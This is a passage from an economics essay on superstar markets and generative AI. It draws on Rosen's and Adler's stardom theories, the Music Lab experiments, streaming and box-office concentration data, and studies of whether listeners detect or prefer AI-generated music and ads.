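Zhang and Zhang call this gap the "middle-class hollow". In their model, creators just above the generator's quality limit either give up or switch to using the generator, while the best continue by hand. If the generator keeps improving, the gap moves up with it. Their simulation of a market with 50 human creators is weak evidence that a human elite will last, because they chose the settings so that some creators would survive and some would not. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) similarly argues that, across skilled work in general, earlier automation hollowed out routine middle-skill jobs and generative AI extends the pressure to higher-skilled ones.

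Once generated work is nearly as good as the best human work, stars who set their own prices lose income before they lose their audience. A film that sells 10 million tickets at $16.30 takes in $163 million. If a free rival is 90 percent as good, the same tickets bring in at most $44 million. A film that cost $100 million to make would then lose money even if the producer kept every dollar, although audiences still thought it the best available. Expensive films are therefore vulnerable well before generated ones match them. A singer on a subscription service could face an equally close rival and keep every play. The main threats to that singer's royalties would be lower subscription fees or dilution of the royalty pool.

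If generated work becomes better than the best human work, the singer loses that protection too, and in the model all attentive listeners leave at once. The person who typed the instruction may not get the money they used to spend on the singer. When several companies own equally good generators, none can charge extra for quality, and competition passes the gain on to platforms or audiences. A company whose generator is clearly better than the rest could collect the rent that used to go to the star.

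Luo and colleagues find that human creators might still earn something by supplying training data. If a platform shares no revenue from generated work, it has to keep creators' own sales high enough for them to stay, because it loses their data when they leave. If it must pay them for the data, they will stay even without sales, so the platform raises the price of human work and steers buyers to the generator. The weaker creator loses all sales first, and the better one does too when the generator matches the quality of that creator's work. Both still earn more than they would without the payments. These results all depend on the platform still needing their work to improve its generator.

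Some kinds of work have already reached the last stage. Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI-designed games fetched higher prices than AI-assisted games by human designers, including professionals, but they are unsure whether this extends to superstar markets such as music. In Rosen's model, buyers care only about quality and full price, so a star whom a generator has surpassed has no buyers left. Liu and Zhu's model allows for differences in taste, and sellers facing a strong AI rival give up on casual customers and cater to the people whose tastes already fit their work best. A singer in that position would have a smaller audience, made up mostly of devoted fans.

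## How much of stardom is popularity and luck?

Rosen traces stars' incomes to differences in talent, but in 1985 the economist Moshe Adler proposed that many artists are talented enough to be stars, and that a few become stars because people want to follow the artists other people follow. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005), a handbook chapter with the same title as his 1985 article, restates the theory and answers its critics.

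### How one of several equals becomes the star

Adler starts from consumption capital, an idea he takes from Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). People enjoy an artist more when they can discuss the music with friends and read about it, and both are easier when the artist is popular.

Imagine three equally good singers, Ada, Bea and Cal. An hour of music by any of them is worth $10 to a listener. Being able to talk about the singer is worth up to $5 more, in proportion to the share of other listeners who follow the same singer. The first 100 listeners choose at random, and 38 pick Ada, 33 Bea and 29 Cal. For the next listener, an hour of Ada's music is worth $11.90, Bea's $11.65 and Cal's $11.45. If the next 100 listeners all choose Ada for that reason, she has 69 percent of the audience, and an hour of her music is worth $13.45, compared with about $10.80 for Bea's.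 Bea's fans then start switching to Ada, unless what they already know about Bea's songs is worth more to them than the difference.

Once everyone follows Ada, an hour of her music is worth $15. Listeners would be just as well off if they had all settled on Cal, but nobody gains by switching alone. An hour of music from a fourth singer, who is equally good but unknown, is worth only $10. Even if that singer's music is free, Ada can charge almost $5 an hour without losing her audience. In Rosen's model, she could not charge anything for her talent if an equally good rival were free. On a subscription service, where neither singer costs extra, the newcomer's music would have to be 50 percent better than Ada's to be worth as much to listeners. Adler goes further than this example and argues that an equally talented artist cannot win over the star's audience at any lower price.

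Listeners can also mistake popularity for talent. To compare two singers fairly, a listener would have to know both equally well, and few do. Adler thinks audiences therefore conclude that the less familiar artist "is not as good", and that unsuccessful artists deserve their lack of success.

Artists can try to buy an early lead instead of leaving it to chance. Adler mentions authors who buy copies of their own books to get onto the bestseller list and musicians who pay disc jockeys to play their records. The economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot objected that equally talented rivals would spend so much on promotion that the winner's net income would shrink. Adler replied that each would spend little, because each has only a small chance of winning. If 1,000 equally talented artists compete for a career worth $10 million, none should spend more than $10,000, so the winner keeps almost all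 of the $10 million.

A third theory, by Glenn MacDonald, gives audiences a different reason to prefer familiar names. Any performer can have a good or a bad night, but some have good nights more often. Performers who start badly tend to quit, so those with good early reviews are more likely to perform well than newcomers and can charge more. A star's reputation is therefore evidence of talent, whereas in Adler's theory it could have started by accident.

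### Running the same market eight times

Sales figures cannot show how much of a success was luck, because each release happens only once. MCA Records spent $2.2 million on the singer Carly Hennessy's first album, which sold 378 copies in three months. Nobody can repeat that release under the same conditions to see whether the album would fail again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running several copies of a small music market at the same time.

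Salganik and colleagues recruited 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans, through a website for teenagers. The participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. To make sure the bands were unknown, the researchers excluded any that toured widely and showed the list to two music experts, who recognised none of the names.

A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Salganik and colleagues used their choices to measure each song's appeal when people choose independently. The rest each joined one of eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people, where they could also see how often earlier members of the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random order and then, for the eight worlds, with the most downloaded songs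 at the top.

Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give these results for the participants who could see download counts:

| | Random order | Most downloaded first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a participant played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of playing a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
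| Gini coefficient of downloads, lowest to highest world | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

In the second experiment, the Gini coefficient was only 0.19 when people chose independently. The songs were the same, so the extra inequality came from people seeing others' choices and from the order of the list.

Success was also harder to predict. A song's share of downloads differed more between two of the worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Sorting the list made the differences between worlds about 50 percent larger, though that increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

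Salganik and Watts then repeated the sorted version with 2,930 older and more international participants. Success was about as unequal as before, but more predictable. These participants played about seven songs each, twice as many as the teenagers, which Salganik and Watts suspect made them less likely to overlook the good ones. If so, luck should matter more on a streaming service, where nobody can sample one song in seven from a catalogue of tens of millions.

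### False popularity

In another experiment, published in 2008, Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' download counts after a start-up period, so that participants saw the most popular song at the bottom of the list with the count of the least popular, and the least popular at the top. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered.

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) thinks this recovery is the more important result. He examined the 20 pairs of songs in which Salganik and Watts had swapped the download counts in favour of the worse song. In every pair, the better song was gaining ground when the experiment ended. In the most extreme pair, made up of the most and least popular songs, later participants downloaded the former favourite 99 times and the former loser 58 times in one world, and 75 and 74 times in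 the other. So false popularity was wearing off, but in the second world it was still strong enough to keep the two songs almost level.

Van de Rijt explains the recovery with simple arithmetic. Suppose only 15 percent of people would choose song A over song B on their own, but by accident 95 percent of the first group chose A. If the next group weighs its own taste and the crowd's choice equally, 55 percent of its members will choose A. Once that group is as large as the first, A's overall share is 75 percent, so only 45 percent of the next newcomers choose it. A keeps its lead permanently only if newcomers choose it at least as often as their predecessors did.

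The original experiments show the same drift. With the songs in random order, the correlation between a song's popularity and its independently measured appeal averaged 0.63 across the eight worlds for the first half of the downloads and 0.78 for the second, close to the 0.79 that van de Rijt calculates for people who saw no counts. With the list sorted by popularity, the average rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with a benchmark of 0.75. Prominent placement seems to have slowed the correction. In van de Rijt's own online experiment, people made seven choices between pairs of pictures, song clips or texts, and the worse option in each pair started with a false lead. With enough participants, the better option overtook it every time.

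None of these experiments tests Adler's theory directly. Participants could not discuss the songs with one another, and they had no time to become fans. They could use popularity to decide which songs to try, but its influence fades once a listener has heard the song. In Adler's theory, popularity makes a song more enjoyable, so the song keeps that advantage even after listeners hear a better one. Van de Rijt deliberately left out cases where unpopularity makes something less valuable or harder to find. Salganik and Watts's Music Lab experiments do show that chance can shape a ranking even without fandom.

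### Separating talent from popularity

Nobody has a good measure of musical talent, so it is hard to test how much of an artist's success talent leaves unexplained. Schulze describes an attempt by the economist William Hamlen, who compared the record sales of 115 singers with the harmonic richness of their voices. Singers with richer voices sold more records, but sales rose less than in proportion to voice quality, whereas Rosen predicts that they rise more than in proportion. Bob Dylan's success is a reason to doubt the measure, since few people buy his records for his voice.

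Kee Chung and Raymond Cox looked instead at how many gold records each performer had earned between 1958 and 1989. The numbers matched a formula in which the share of performers with exactly $i$ gold records is

$$f(i) = \frac{1}{i(i+1)}$$

Half of the performers have one gold record, a sixth have two and a twelfth have three. Popularity alone can produce this pattern if each buyer usually picks records in proportion to their past sales and occasionally tries a new one. Chung and Cox concluded that the winners were lucky. Schulze points out that buyers who preferred the best records, but had somewhat different tastes and liked variety, could produce the same numbers.

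Better evidence of luck comes from the Queen Elisabeth piano competition. Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found that the randomly assigned order in which pianists play affects the results. Pianists who place highly have more successful careers afterwards, so some of that success began with a lucky draw. Adler suggests that the prize helps audiences settle on the same pianists to follow. A prize may also bring a pianist more engagements and practice, which would help even if audiences cared only about quality.

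Sport is easier to study than the arts because all competitors do the same thing, and observers can count goals or time a race. An artist can invent a style that suits an unusual gift. Gergaud and Verardi's *Untalented but Successful?* (2021) reports that Egon Franck and Stephan Nüesch studied German football using six indicators of talent, and found that both talent and popularity raised the market value of star players. An earlier study of Italian football had found that pay was more unequal than talent, but that fits both Rosen's theory and Adler's. Franck and Nüesch's result is more useful because they also measured popularity. It suggests that Rosen and Adler are each partly right about football. Adler expects differences in talent to be smaller in the arts, which would leave more room for popularity, but this is hard to check without a measure of artistic talent.

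Gergaud and Verardi studied Pokémon trading cards, an unusual market because a measure of talent is printed on the product. Each card has a level that sums up how well the character attacks and survives in the game. They compared the levels with shop prices in 2000 and 2002, adjusting for rarity and other features. In 2000, prices hardly changed with level up to 50 and then rose steeply, which is the kind of curve Rosen predicts. Going from level 50 to 60 added $1.40 to the price, and going from 70 to 80 added $4.44.

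Cards for two weak characters, Pikachu and Squirtle, cost far more than their level and rarity could explain. Both characters had prominent roles in a Pokémon film released a few months earlier. By 2002 their premium had disappeared, and cards for other weak characters had one instead. Gergaud and Verardi regard Pikachu as a star of Adler's kind and conclude that such fame fades faster than fame based on talent. Two cards are little evidence for this, especially as Pikachu remained famous. Collectors may also have paid for Pikachu's charm, which the printed level does not measure.

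### What the theories predict for generated songs

A generated song needs only to match the star's quality to compete if Rosen is right, but if Adler is right, equal quality is not enough because an unknown maker has no following. Fans who already know Ada's songs well would switch only if generated music were more than 50 percent better.

Adler's theory implies that fame protects an act from new competitors, whether the act is human or generated. A human singer with no audience faces the same barrier as a generated one. In the theory, listeners looking for someone new choose at random among equally good acts. If 1,000 unknown human singers are good enough and 9,000 equally good generated acts join them, the chance that the next star is human falls to one in ten, provided listeners treat them alike. At two cents a song, someone could enter 1,000 songs in this lottery for $20, though most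 would never get the first listener they need to build an audience.

The maker of a generated act can also try to build a following for it. They can give it a name, a face and a life story, and keep releasing songs in the same style, so that fans have something to learn and talk about. Pikachu shows that fans can give this kind of attention to a character that isn't a person, although it had a film and a large company behind it. Sienna Rose, an AI artist with millions of plays on Spotify, got the kind of publicity Adler thinks makes stars when the BBC ran a feature about who or what she was.

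*Dream machine* argues that such acts have limited success because they chart and earn money but lose public attention once news coverage stops. This fits Adler's theory, but most of the essay's examples had been in the news for less than a year when it appeared in June 2026. Most human acts that have one hit don't become stars either, so these acts should be compared with human newcomers who had similar early success.

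A streaming service that owned generated tracks could give them an early lead by listing them first. In the Music Lab, sorting the list more than doubled the chance that a participant would play the top song. Attentive listeners would resist this to some extent, as participants did when Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts. Those participants also downloaded fewer songs overall. People playing music in the background would probably correct the ranking much less.

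In Adler's theory, stardom depends on shared knowledge, which plays alone do not create. A service that recommends a different generated song to each listener may collect millions of plays without giving any two friends a song to talk about. To make a generated star, the service would have to promote the same act to a large audience until people started recommending it to one another.

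## How concentrated is demand, and what happened when production became cheaper before?

Hits account for very different shares of demand in cinemas, at concerts and on streaming services. Recording and filming became much cheaper well before AI could generate songs, so past figures give some idea of who gains when the first copy costs less to make.

### Songs and artists

Streaming services carried 253 million tracks at the end of 2025, according to the *Year-End Music Report* (2026) from Luminate, the data company behind the Billboard charts. Almost half of the tracks had ten plays or fewer that year, including about 55 million with none. The 541,000 tracks with between 1 million and 50 million plays each were 0.2 percent of the catalogue and accounted for 49.4 percent of all listening. Another 12,300 or so had more than 50 million plays, and 29 of those passed a billion.

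These tiers also give a minimum for the top 1 percent's share of plays. About 2.87 million tracks, or 1.1 percent, had more than 100,000 plays each. If every other track had the most plays its tier allows, those tracks would total about 700 billion of the year's 5.1 trillion plays. The top 1.1 percent therefore accounted for at least 86 percent of plays. The 88 percent of tracks with 1,000 plays or fewer accounted for less than 1 percent.

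Uploads that few people play inflate such percentages, just as ten unplayed newcomers raised the top artists' share in the earlier example. The catalogue grew by 37.9 million tracks in 2025, and 86 percent of that growth was in tracks with 100 plays or fewer. Comparing artists at the same rank in different years avoids this problem.

Spotify publishes the number of artists whose music earned more than certain amounts, counting royalties for recordings and songwriting together, before labels and publishers take their share. In 2025, 1,540 artists passed $1 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026). Between them they earned at least $2.86 billion, or 26 percent of everything Spotify paid out. The article also gives the counts for 2017. A Pareto curve drawn between those thresholds gives a rough idea of what an artist at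 the same rank earned then:

| Rank | Royalties in 2017 (estimate) | Royalties in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $3.6 million | $10 million | 2.8 times |
| 230 | $1.7 million | $5 million | 3.0 times |
| 1,540 | $290,000 | $1 million | 3.5 times |
| 13,800 | $20,500 | $100,000 | 4.9 times |
| 81,100 | $1,200 | $10,000 | 8.2 times |

Royalties grew more slowly at the top ranks than at lower ones, even though the number of artists above $10 million grew faster than the number above any lower threshold, from 10 to 80. Some of the growth at lower ranks probably comes from countries that have their own stars and where Spotify was small in 2017, so a mid-level American band may have seen little of it. Royalties of $10,000, before the label takes its share, are also not enough to live on.

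The share of musicians above $10,000 depends on who counts as a musician. The 81,100 artists above that level are about a third of the 250,000 people Spotify considers professional or seriously aspiring musicians, but only 0.6 percent of the 13 million who have ever uploaded a track.

### Concerts, cinemas and Netflix

Live music revenue became far more concentrated over the decades in which recording became cheap. The top 1 percent of artists took 26 percent of concert revenue in 1982 and 60 percent in 2017, the economist Alan Krueger wrote in *The Economics of Rihanna's Superstardom* (The New York Times, 2019). *Scaling peaks*, an extract from his book *Rockonomics*, puts the top 5 percent's share at 85 percent. More bands could release music through home studios and online distribution, but this did not bring them large concert audiences.

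The ten biggest films of 2025 took 38 percent of cinema revenue in the United States and Canada, or $3.28 billion out of $8.69 billion, according to The Numbers' *Domestic Theatrical Market Summary for 2025*, which covers about 670 films. The top ten's share was 34.5 percent in 2015 and 29.7 percent in 2012, according to Box Office Mojo figures quoted in Raritania's *The "Top-Heavy" 2015 Box Office* (2016). The two compilers may count slightly differently, but 2012 had set a record at the time. Nine of the top ten in 2025 were sequels, remakes or adaptations of something audiences already knew, and the other was the horror film *Sinners*.

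The leaders' share is even higher over shorter periods, because fewer films are competing. In June 2026, seven films took 62 percent of the world's box office, according to the cinema analysts Gower Street (2026). Five films had passed $1 billion worldwide by late August. But Mondello (2026), in *Hollywood's summer box office is glowing*, points out that American cinemas had sold only 547 million tickets by mid-August, compared with 796 million by the same point in 2019. They also showed about 300 films over the summer instead of 400.

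Viewing on Netflix is spread much more evenly. Subscribers watched 97 billion hours between January and June 2026, according to Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026). No Film School's *97 Billion Hours* (2026) reports that the leading series, the thriller *His & Hers*, accounted for 454 million of those hours and the leading film, *War Machine*, for 267 million. Each was less than half of one percent of the total. Even *KPop Demon Hunters*, which set a record with 482 million views in the second half of 2025, would have accounted for only about 1 percent of that period's viewing if it had been two hours long.

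Films made up 23 billion of the 97 billion hours watched on Netflix, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Viewership in 2026* (2026). The ten most-watched films had just over a billion views in total. If their average length was about that of *War Machine*, they accounted for roughly 8 percent of film viewing, about a fifth of the top ten's share in cinemas. Among series, the most-watched had 104 million views, the fiftieth about 21 million and the thousandth more than 2 million.

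Much of the difference probably comes from how often people choose. North American cinemas sold 768 million tickets in 2025, or about two per person. Someone who sees two films a year tends to see the ones everybody is talking about. A household that watches Netflix every evening gets through the hits quickly and then needs something else, which it can watch at no extra charge. Work that is good but not among the best therefore has a better chance of finding an audience where people have many hours to fill.

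Parrot Analytics' *Moviegoer Tastes Grew More Diverse, Pivoted Away From Blockbusters After the Pandemic* (2024) estimates audience interest instead of counting tickets, and also finds low concentration among films. By that measure, the top 1 percent of films attracted 11.4 percent of American demand in the first half of 2024, the lowest share since 2021.

A new work, human or generated, also competes with older work that people still like. In Luminate's sample of the 500,000 most-played tracks, more than half of American song streams in 2025 went to music released before 2020. Fleetwood Mac's "Dreams", from 1977, had 387 million plays and ranked 28th. Nearly half of the viewing of Netflix's own productions in early 2025 went to titles released in 2023 or earlier, according to the company's *What We Watched the First Half of 2025*.

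### The long-tail dispute

Until the 1990s, a record or book had to sell well enough to justify its space on a shop's shelf. Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Long Tail* (2006) that online shops had removed this limit. He expected sales to shift from hits to the long tail of obscure titles, and smaller producers to find niche markets.

In 2003, Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors estimated that consumers gained as much as $1.03 billion in 2000 from being able to buy books online that their local shops did not stock. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) cites this estimate and mentions a later objection to such calculations, which is that shops choose their stock to suit local tastes, so their customers miss less than a comparison of catalogue sizes would suggest.

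Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School disputed Anderson's prediction in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2008. On Rhapsody, an early music subscription service, the top 1 percent of titles accounted for 32 percent of plays and the top 10 percent for 78 percent. Elberse also found that the people who chose obscure titles were mostly heavy consumers, and that they liked those titles less than the hits. She advised producers to keep concentrating their money on likely blockbusters, and later expanded the argument into a book, *Blockbusters*.

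Brynjolfsson and Elberse were partly answering different questions, since a reader who finds an out-of-print book on beekeeping gains from the long tail even if bestsellers take a larger share of sales than before. What counts as the tail also depends on the size of the catalogue. The top 1.1 percent of tracks in 2025 came to 2.87 million, far more than any record shop could stock. If the tail means whatever a record shop had no room for, parts of it have done well. Spotify says that more artists now earn $100,000 a year from its service than record shops stocked at the height of the CD era.

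Anderson's long-tail prediction failed if the long tail means the works that each sell very little. Krueger wrote that the prediction had yet to materialise in music and that the middle had dropped out as listeners turned to a few superstars. His first claim still holds for the 88 percent of tracks that together get less than 1 percent of listening. His claim about the middle fits concerts better than streaming, where Spotify's middle ranks have since gained on the top.

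The evidence is clearer for film, where ticket sales became more concentrated as the number of releases grew. MatthewBall.co's *What A Century (Plus a Pandemic) Does to Moviegoing* reports that American cinemas showed about 350 new films a year at the start of the century and 900 in 2019. The six major studios released about 100 a year throughout, so nearly all the extra films came from other companies. But the majors' share of ticket sales rose from a little over 70 percent to about 85 percent, so the average film from outside the majors had about a sixth of its former market share. A student thesis by Drost likewise finds that revenue became more concentrated in the top films after streaming arrived.

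The major labels also still dominate the biggest songs. In early 2026, independent distributors had only about 5 percent of American streams among songs with 100 million to 500 million plays, though their share grew in the middle tiers, according to Luminate's *Midyear Report* (2026). The 5 percent figure understates how many successful artists began without a major label, because labels often sign self-releasing artists who do well. More than a third of the artists who earned over $10,000 on Spotify in 2025 released their own music or had started out that way.

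### Why studios cannot pick the hits

Cheaper production adds hits only if producers had been rejecting some by mistake. They probably had, if hits are as hard to predict as *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry* (De Vany and Walls, 1999) claims. The paper studied 2,015 films released between 1984 and 1996 and found that the largest revenues follow a Pareto curve whose exponent, $\alpha$, is less than 2. This makes the variance infinite, because calculating it involves integrating $x^{1-\alpha}$ over all possible revenues $x$, and that integral grows without limit. A studio can still estimate the average, but a few blockbusters dominate it, and no margin of error around a forecast is wide enough.

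Success also doesn't level off at any particular size. With an exponent of 1.5, a film on the curve has a 35 percent chance of doubling its revenue, whether it has earned $50 million or $300 million so far.

De Vany and Walls trace this to what audiences tell one another. About two-thirds of films have their best week when they open, and the rest benefit from word of mouth. *Waterworld*, which starred Kevin Costner and had a budget of $175 million, opened on more than 2,000 screens and was down to 500 by its tenth week. *Home Alone* had no stars and a much smaller budget. It opened on about 1,000 screens, was on more than 2,000 by its eighth week and earned nearly four times as much as *Waterworld*.

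They conclude that revenue forecasts have "zero precision" and that no amount of star power can make a film a hit. Later research partly supports them on stars. *Empirical Generalizations on the Impact of Stars on the Economic Success*, which pools 61 studies, finds that researchers greatly overstate a star's effect on revenue if they ignore that stars tend to end up in promising projects.

But "zero precision" goes too far as a description of the whole business. Disney released 15 of the 2025 films under its own name, and they averaged $131 million each in North America, compared with $13 million for all films. Knowing only the distributor's name would have made it much easier to guess how a film would do. Disney's films had large budgets, familiar characters and wide releases, so the studio may have partly bought its success instead of foreseeing it. A cheap film without those advantages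 has much poorer odds, even if nobody can say which cheap films will succeed.

### What cheap recording did for music

The cost of making and distributing music has already fallen sharply once, when computers replaced much of the recording studio and the internet replaced physical delivery. The number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008, even though file-sharing helped to cut the industry's revenue. Aguiar and Waldfogel asked what listeners gained from the extra music.

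In their model, a label cannot see how much a song will earn, $y$. It sees only an estimate,

$$y' = y + \nu$$

where $\nu$ is the label's error, and it releases the song if $y'$ is higher than the cost, $T$. When $T$ falls, the label releases more songs. If it never made mistakes, the new ones would all earn less than the worst of the old ones. If it does make mistakes, some of the songs it used to reject turn out to be hits.

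Suppose nine songs will be worth 100, 50, 20, 10, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to listeners, and a label can afford to release only three. If it can predict these values, it releases the best three, worth 170, and when costs fall enough to release all nine, the other six add only 25. If it has to pick at random, its three songs are worth 65 on average, and the other six add 130. The same fall in costs is therefore worth about five times as much to listeners when the label can't predict at all, and real labels are somewhere between these two cases.

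Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated the benefit of the tripling in new songs using sales of digital tracks in 17 countries in 2011. They measured how much listeners liked each song and how well information available before its release would have predicted that. They then worked out which third of the new songs labels would have released if costs had stayed high. The tripling gave consumers nearly 20 times as much benefit, beyond what they paid, as it would have if labels had predicted quality perfectly. Including producers' gains and costs, the benefit was more than 10 times as large as it would have been with perfect prediction. An earlier version of the paper put the consumer figure at more than 15 times.

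These are ratios, and the benefit in the denominator is small. Aguiar and Waldfogel are more confident of the ratios than of the dollar values, and the ratios depend heavily on how well labels can predict quality, which nobody knows exactly. They also cite evidence that listeners found the good new songs. Independent labels and new artists took a growing share of the bestselling new music, as we would expect if the old gatekeepers had been rejecting hits.

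Waldfogel's book *Digital Renaissance* (2018) extends the argument to films, television, books and photography, and presents the period as a golden age for audiences. For music, the main evidence comes from his paper *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, which builds three indices of quality, one from critics' retrospective lists and two from how well each year's music continued to sell and get airplay as it aged. None of the three fell after file-sharing began, and the two based on sales and airplay rose.

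This history favours the view that cheaper production leads to more first-rate work. However, the extra albums of the 2000s came from thousands of different bands, each with its own songs. If the extra generated songs vary less than those albums did, they may not lead to more first-rate work.

### How many attempts make up for a lower average

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, a study of books in the period when AI writing tools spread, separate three things that a new technology can change: the number of works, their average quality and how much they vary. If quality follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected quality of the best of $N$ works is

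$$\text{best} = \mu + \sigma\, m(N)$$

where $m(N)$ is the expected maximum of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It grows very slowly. It is about 3.2 for 1,000 works, 4.2 for 50,000 and 4.9 for a million.

Take 1,000 human works with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and compare them with several invented batches of generated work:

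| Works | Mean | Standard deviation | Quality of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human | 0 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 50,000 generated | −1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 50,000 generated | −1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 generated | −1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 50,000 generated | +0.5 | 0.5 | 2.6 |

In the second row, fifty times as many attempts make up for a mean that is one unit lower, and the best generated work equals the best human one. In the third, the generated works vary half as much, and making more of them gives almost no advantage. Matching the best human work would take about 50 quadrillion generated works, which would cost a quadrillion dollars at two cents each.

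The last row describes a reliably competent generator. Its average work is better than the average human work, but its best is well below the best human work. It could do well in background music, where a listener only needs the next song to be good enough, without ever producing a hit.

Even when the best generated work only ties with the best human work, human work that is good but not outstanding can face several generated rivals for each human one. In the second row, about 67 generated works score above 2, compared with 23 human ones. More than 1,100 generated works score above 1, compared with about 160 human ones.

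This assumes that someone can tell which work is best. At three minutes each, 50,000 songs take 2,500 hours to hear. If listeners' time is worth $20 an hour, hearing them all costs $50,000, compared with $1,000 to generate them. Listeners can also misjudge songs. If a talent scout's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with what audiences turn out to like, the song the scout ranks first will, on average, be only half as far above the batch's average as the true best. The scout's choice would score about 1.1 from the 50,000 songs in the second row and 1.6 from the 1,000 human works. The best works in the two batches are equally good, but an imperfect scout does better with the smaller batch because its average is higher.

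Releasing more works therefore produces hits only if the works vary enough in quality and someone finds the good ones. The 55 million tracks that nobody played in 2025 may include some excellent songs, but listeners got nothing from them. Streaming services make good songs easier to find by trying new songs on a few people and recommending the ones that do well. Spotify says over 1,600 artists who now earn more than $100,000 a year first got onto a playlist through Fresh Finds, its programme for new independent acts, though some would have succeeded anyway.

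Online video can do the same for film. Two of the surprise hits of 2026, the low-budget thrillers *Obsession* and *Backrooms*, came from people who had become known on YouTube. Together they earned $460 million in North America, Mondello reports, slightly more than *A Minecraft Movie*, the biggest film of 2025, earned there.

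## Do audiences notice or care that a work was generated?

Rosen's model doesn't include a preference for human-made work, and adding one would change the calculations. Suppose a listener enjoys any song 10 percent less after learning that it is generated. On a subscription service, a generated song would then have to be about 11 percent better than a human one to be equally worth the listener's time. With the same reduction, the free generated film in the cinema example would need 79 percent of the human film's quality to compete, instead of 71 percent.

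A preference for human work protects it only if audiences know what they are hearing or watching. Experiments therefore test whether people can tell generated work from human work, which they prefer without labels, and how labels change their responses. A listener could fail to recognise that a song was generated, like it better than a human one, and still refuse to pay for it after seeing the label.

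### Telling the two apart

In the best-known test of whether listeners can identify generated music, the polling company Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked them which were fully generated. Ipsos ran the test in October 2025 for the streaming service Deezer, which reported that 97 percent failed (Deezer, 2025). All three tracks were rock. Two were generated, and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

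The 97 percent includes everyone who misjudged at least one of the three tracks, so it doesn't mean that 97 percent of people hear no difference. Even if listeners judged each track correctly 80 percent of the time, about half would get at least one wrong. But only 3 percent got all three right, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from random guessing. Perhaps many people made the same mistake, such as taking a polished generated track for a real band. With only three tracks, one misleading track could cause nearly everyone to fail.

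*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether listeners can identify generated songs. The study paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit with songs by independent artists from a collection that predates commercial generators. It kept the answers of 308 participants, who had each heard four pairs. When participants picked one song as the generated one, they were right 53 percent of the time if the songs were paired at random, which is no better than chance. If the two songs sounded alike, they were right 66 percent of the time, or 75 percent for songs with lyrics. A close match probably makes it easier to notice odd vocals and flaws in the sound, and the listeners who mentioned those things did better.

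These percentages leave out the 43 percent of answers in which participants said that both songs were generated, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. If those count as wrong, only about a third of all answers were right. People who had played an instrument for over ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music, while older participants did worse. The generated songs dated from July 2023 to February 2025, so listeners would probably find current ones harder to recognise.

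Few people check the origin of their music while listening at home. In a second Deezer and Ipsos survey of 9,000 people, 74 percent of those who stream music thought their playlists contained no fully generated tracks. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) compares this with Deezer's own records of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026. Nearly 57 percent of them already had at least one generated track in their playlists. Many listeners evidently have generated music in their playlists without knowing it, although the survey and the records cover different people, and one track in a large collection is easy to overlook.

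### Choosing without a label

Some of the best evidence on music comes from *When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026), which reports three studies with German-speaking participants. The first surveyed 2,000 people in 2018 and 2021, before most people had thought much about AI music, and found no clear rejection of it. In the third, run in 2024, 1,248 regular listeners of pop and electronic dance music heard human or generated songs, and the researchers told only some of them which was which. Those who weren't told slightly preferred the generated songs and would pay about the same for either kind.

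Figueiredo and colleagues describe an earlier test by Grötschla and others that also found a general preference for generated songs. Grötschla's team wrote the prompts from each human song's tags, which made the songs in a pair similar in style. But the human songs again came from independent artists, so the result may not hold for the best human musicians.

Generated work did less well against professional advertisements. Ipsos and researchers at Syracuse University showed 20 video ads to 3,000 American consumers for Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough — And That's the Problem* (2026). Ten were from before 2021, and the other ten were fully generated versions of them, according to Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026). The researchers used Google's Gemini to infer briefs from the original ads, then made the new versions from those briefs with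 OpenAI's video generator Sora 2.

App Developer Magazine reports that the human ads scored 14 percent higher than the generated ones on predicted short-term effectiveness and 17 percent higher on long-term benefit to the brand. Viewers also found them more entertaining and imaginative. Yet only 25 percent of those who saw a generated ad were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it, so people can respond less strongly to generated work without recognising it. The human ads came from major brands, which can afford good agencies, so this test comes closer than the music tests to comparing generated work with first-rate human work. Still, Syracuse University calls the gap surprisingly slim.

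People may underestimate how much generated work they like. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to assume humans made the unlabelled pictures they like, whatever their real source. A listener who does the same with songs could enjoy generated music every day and still believe that all of it is bad.

### A market with real payments

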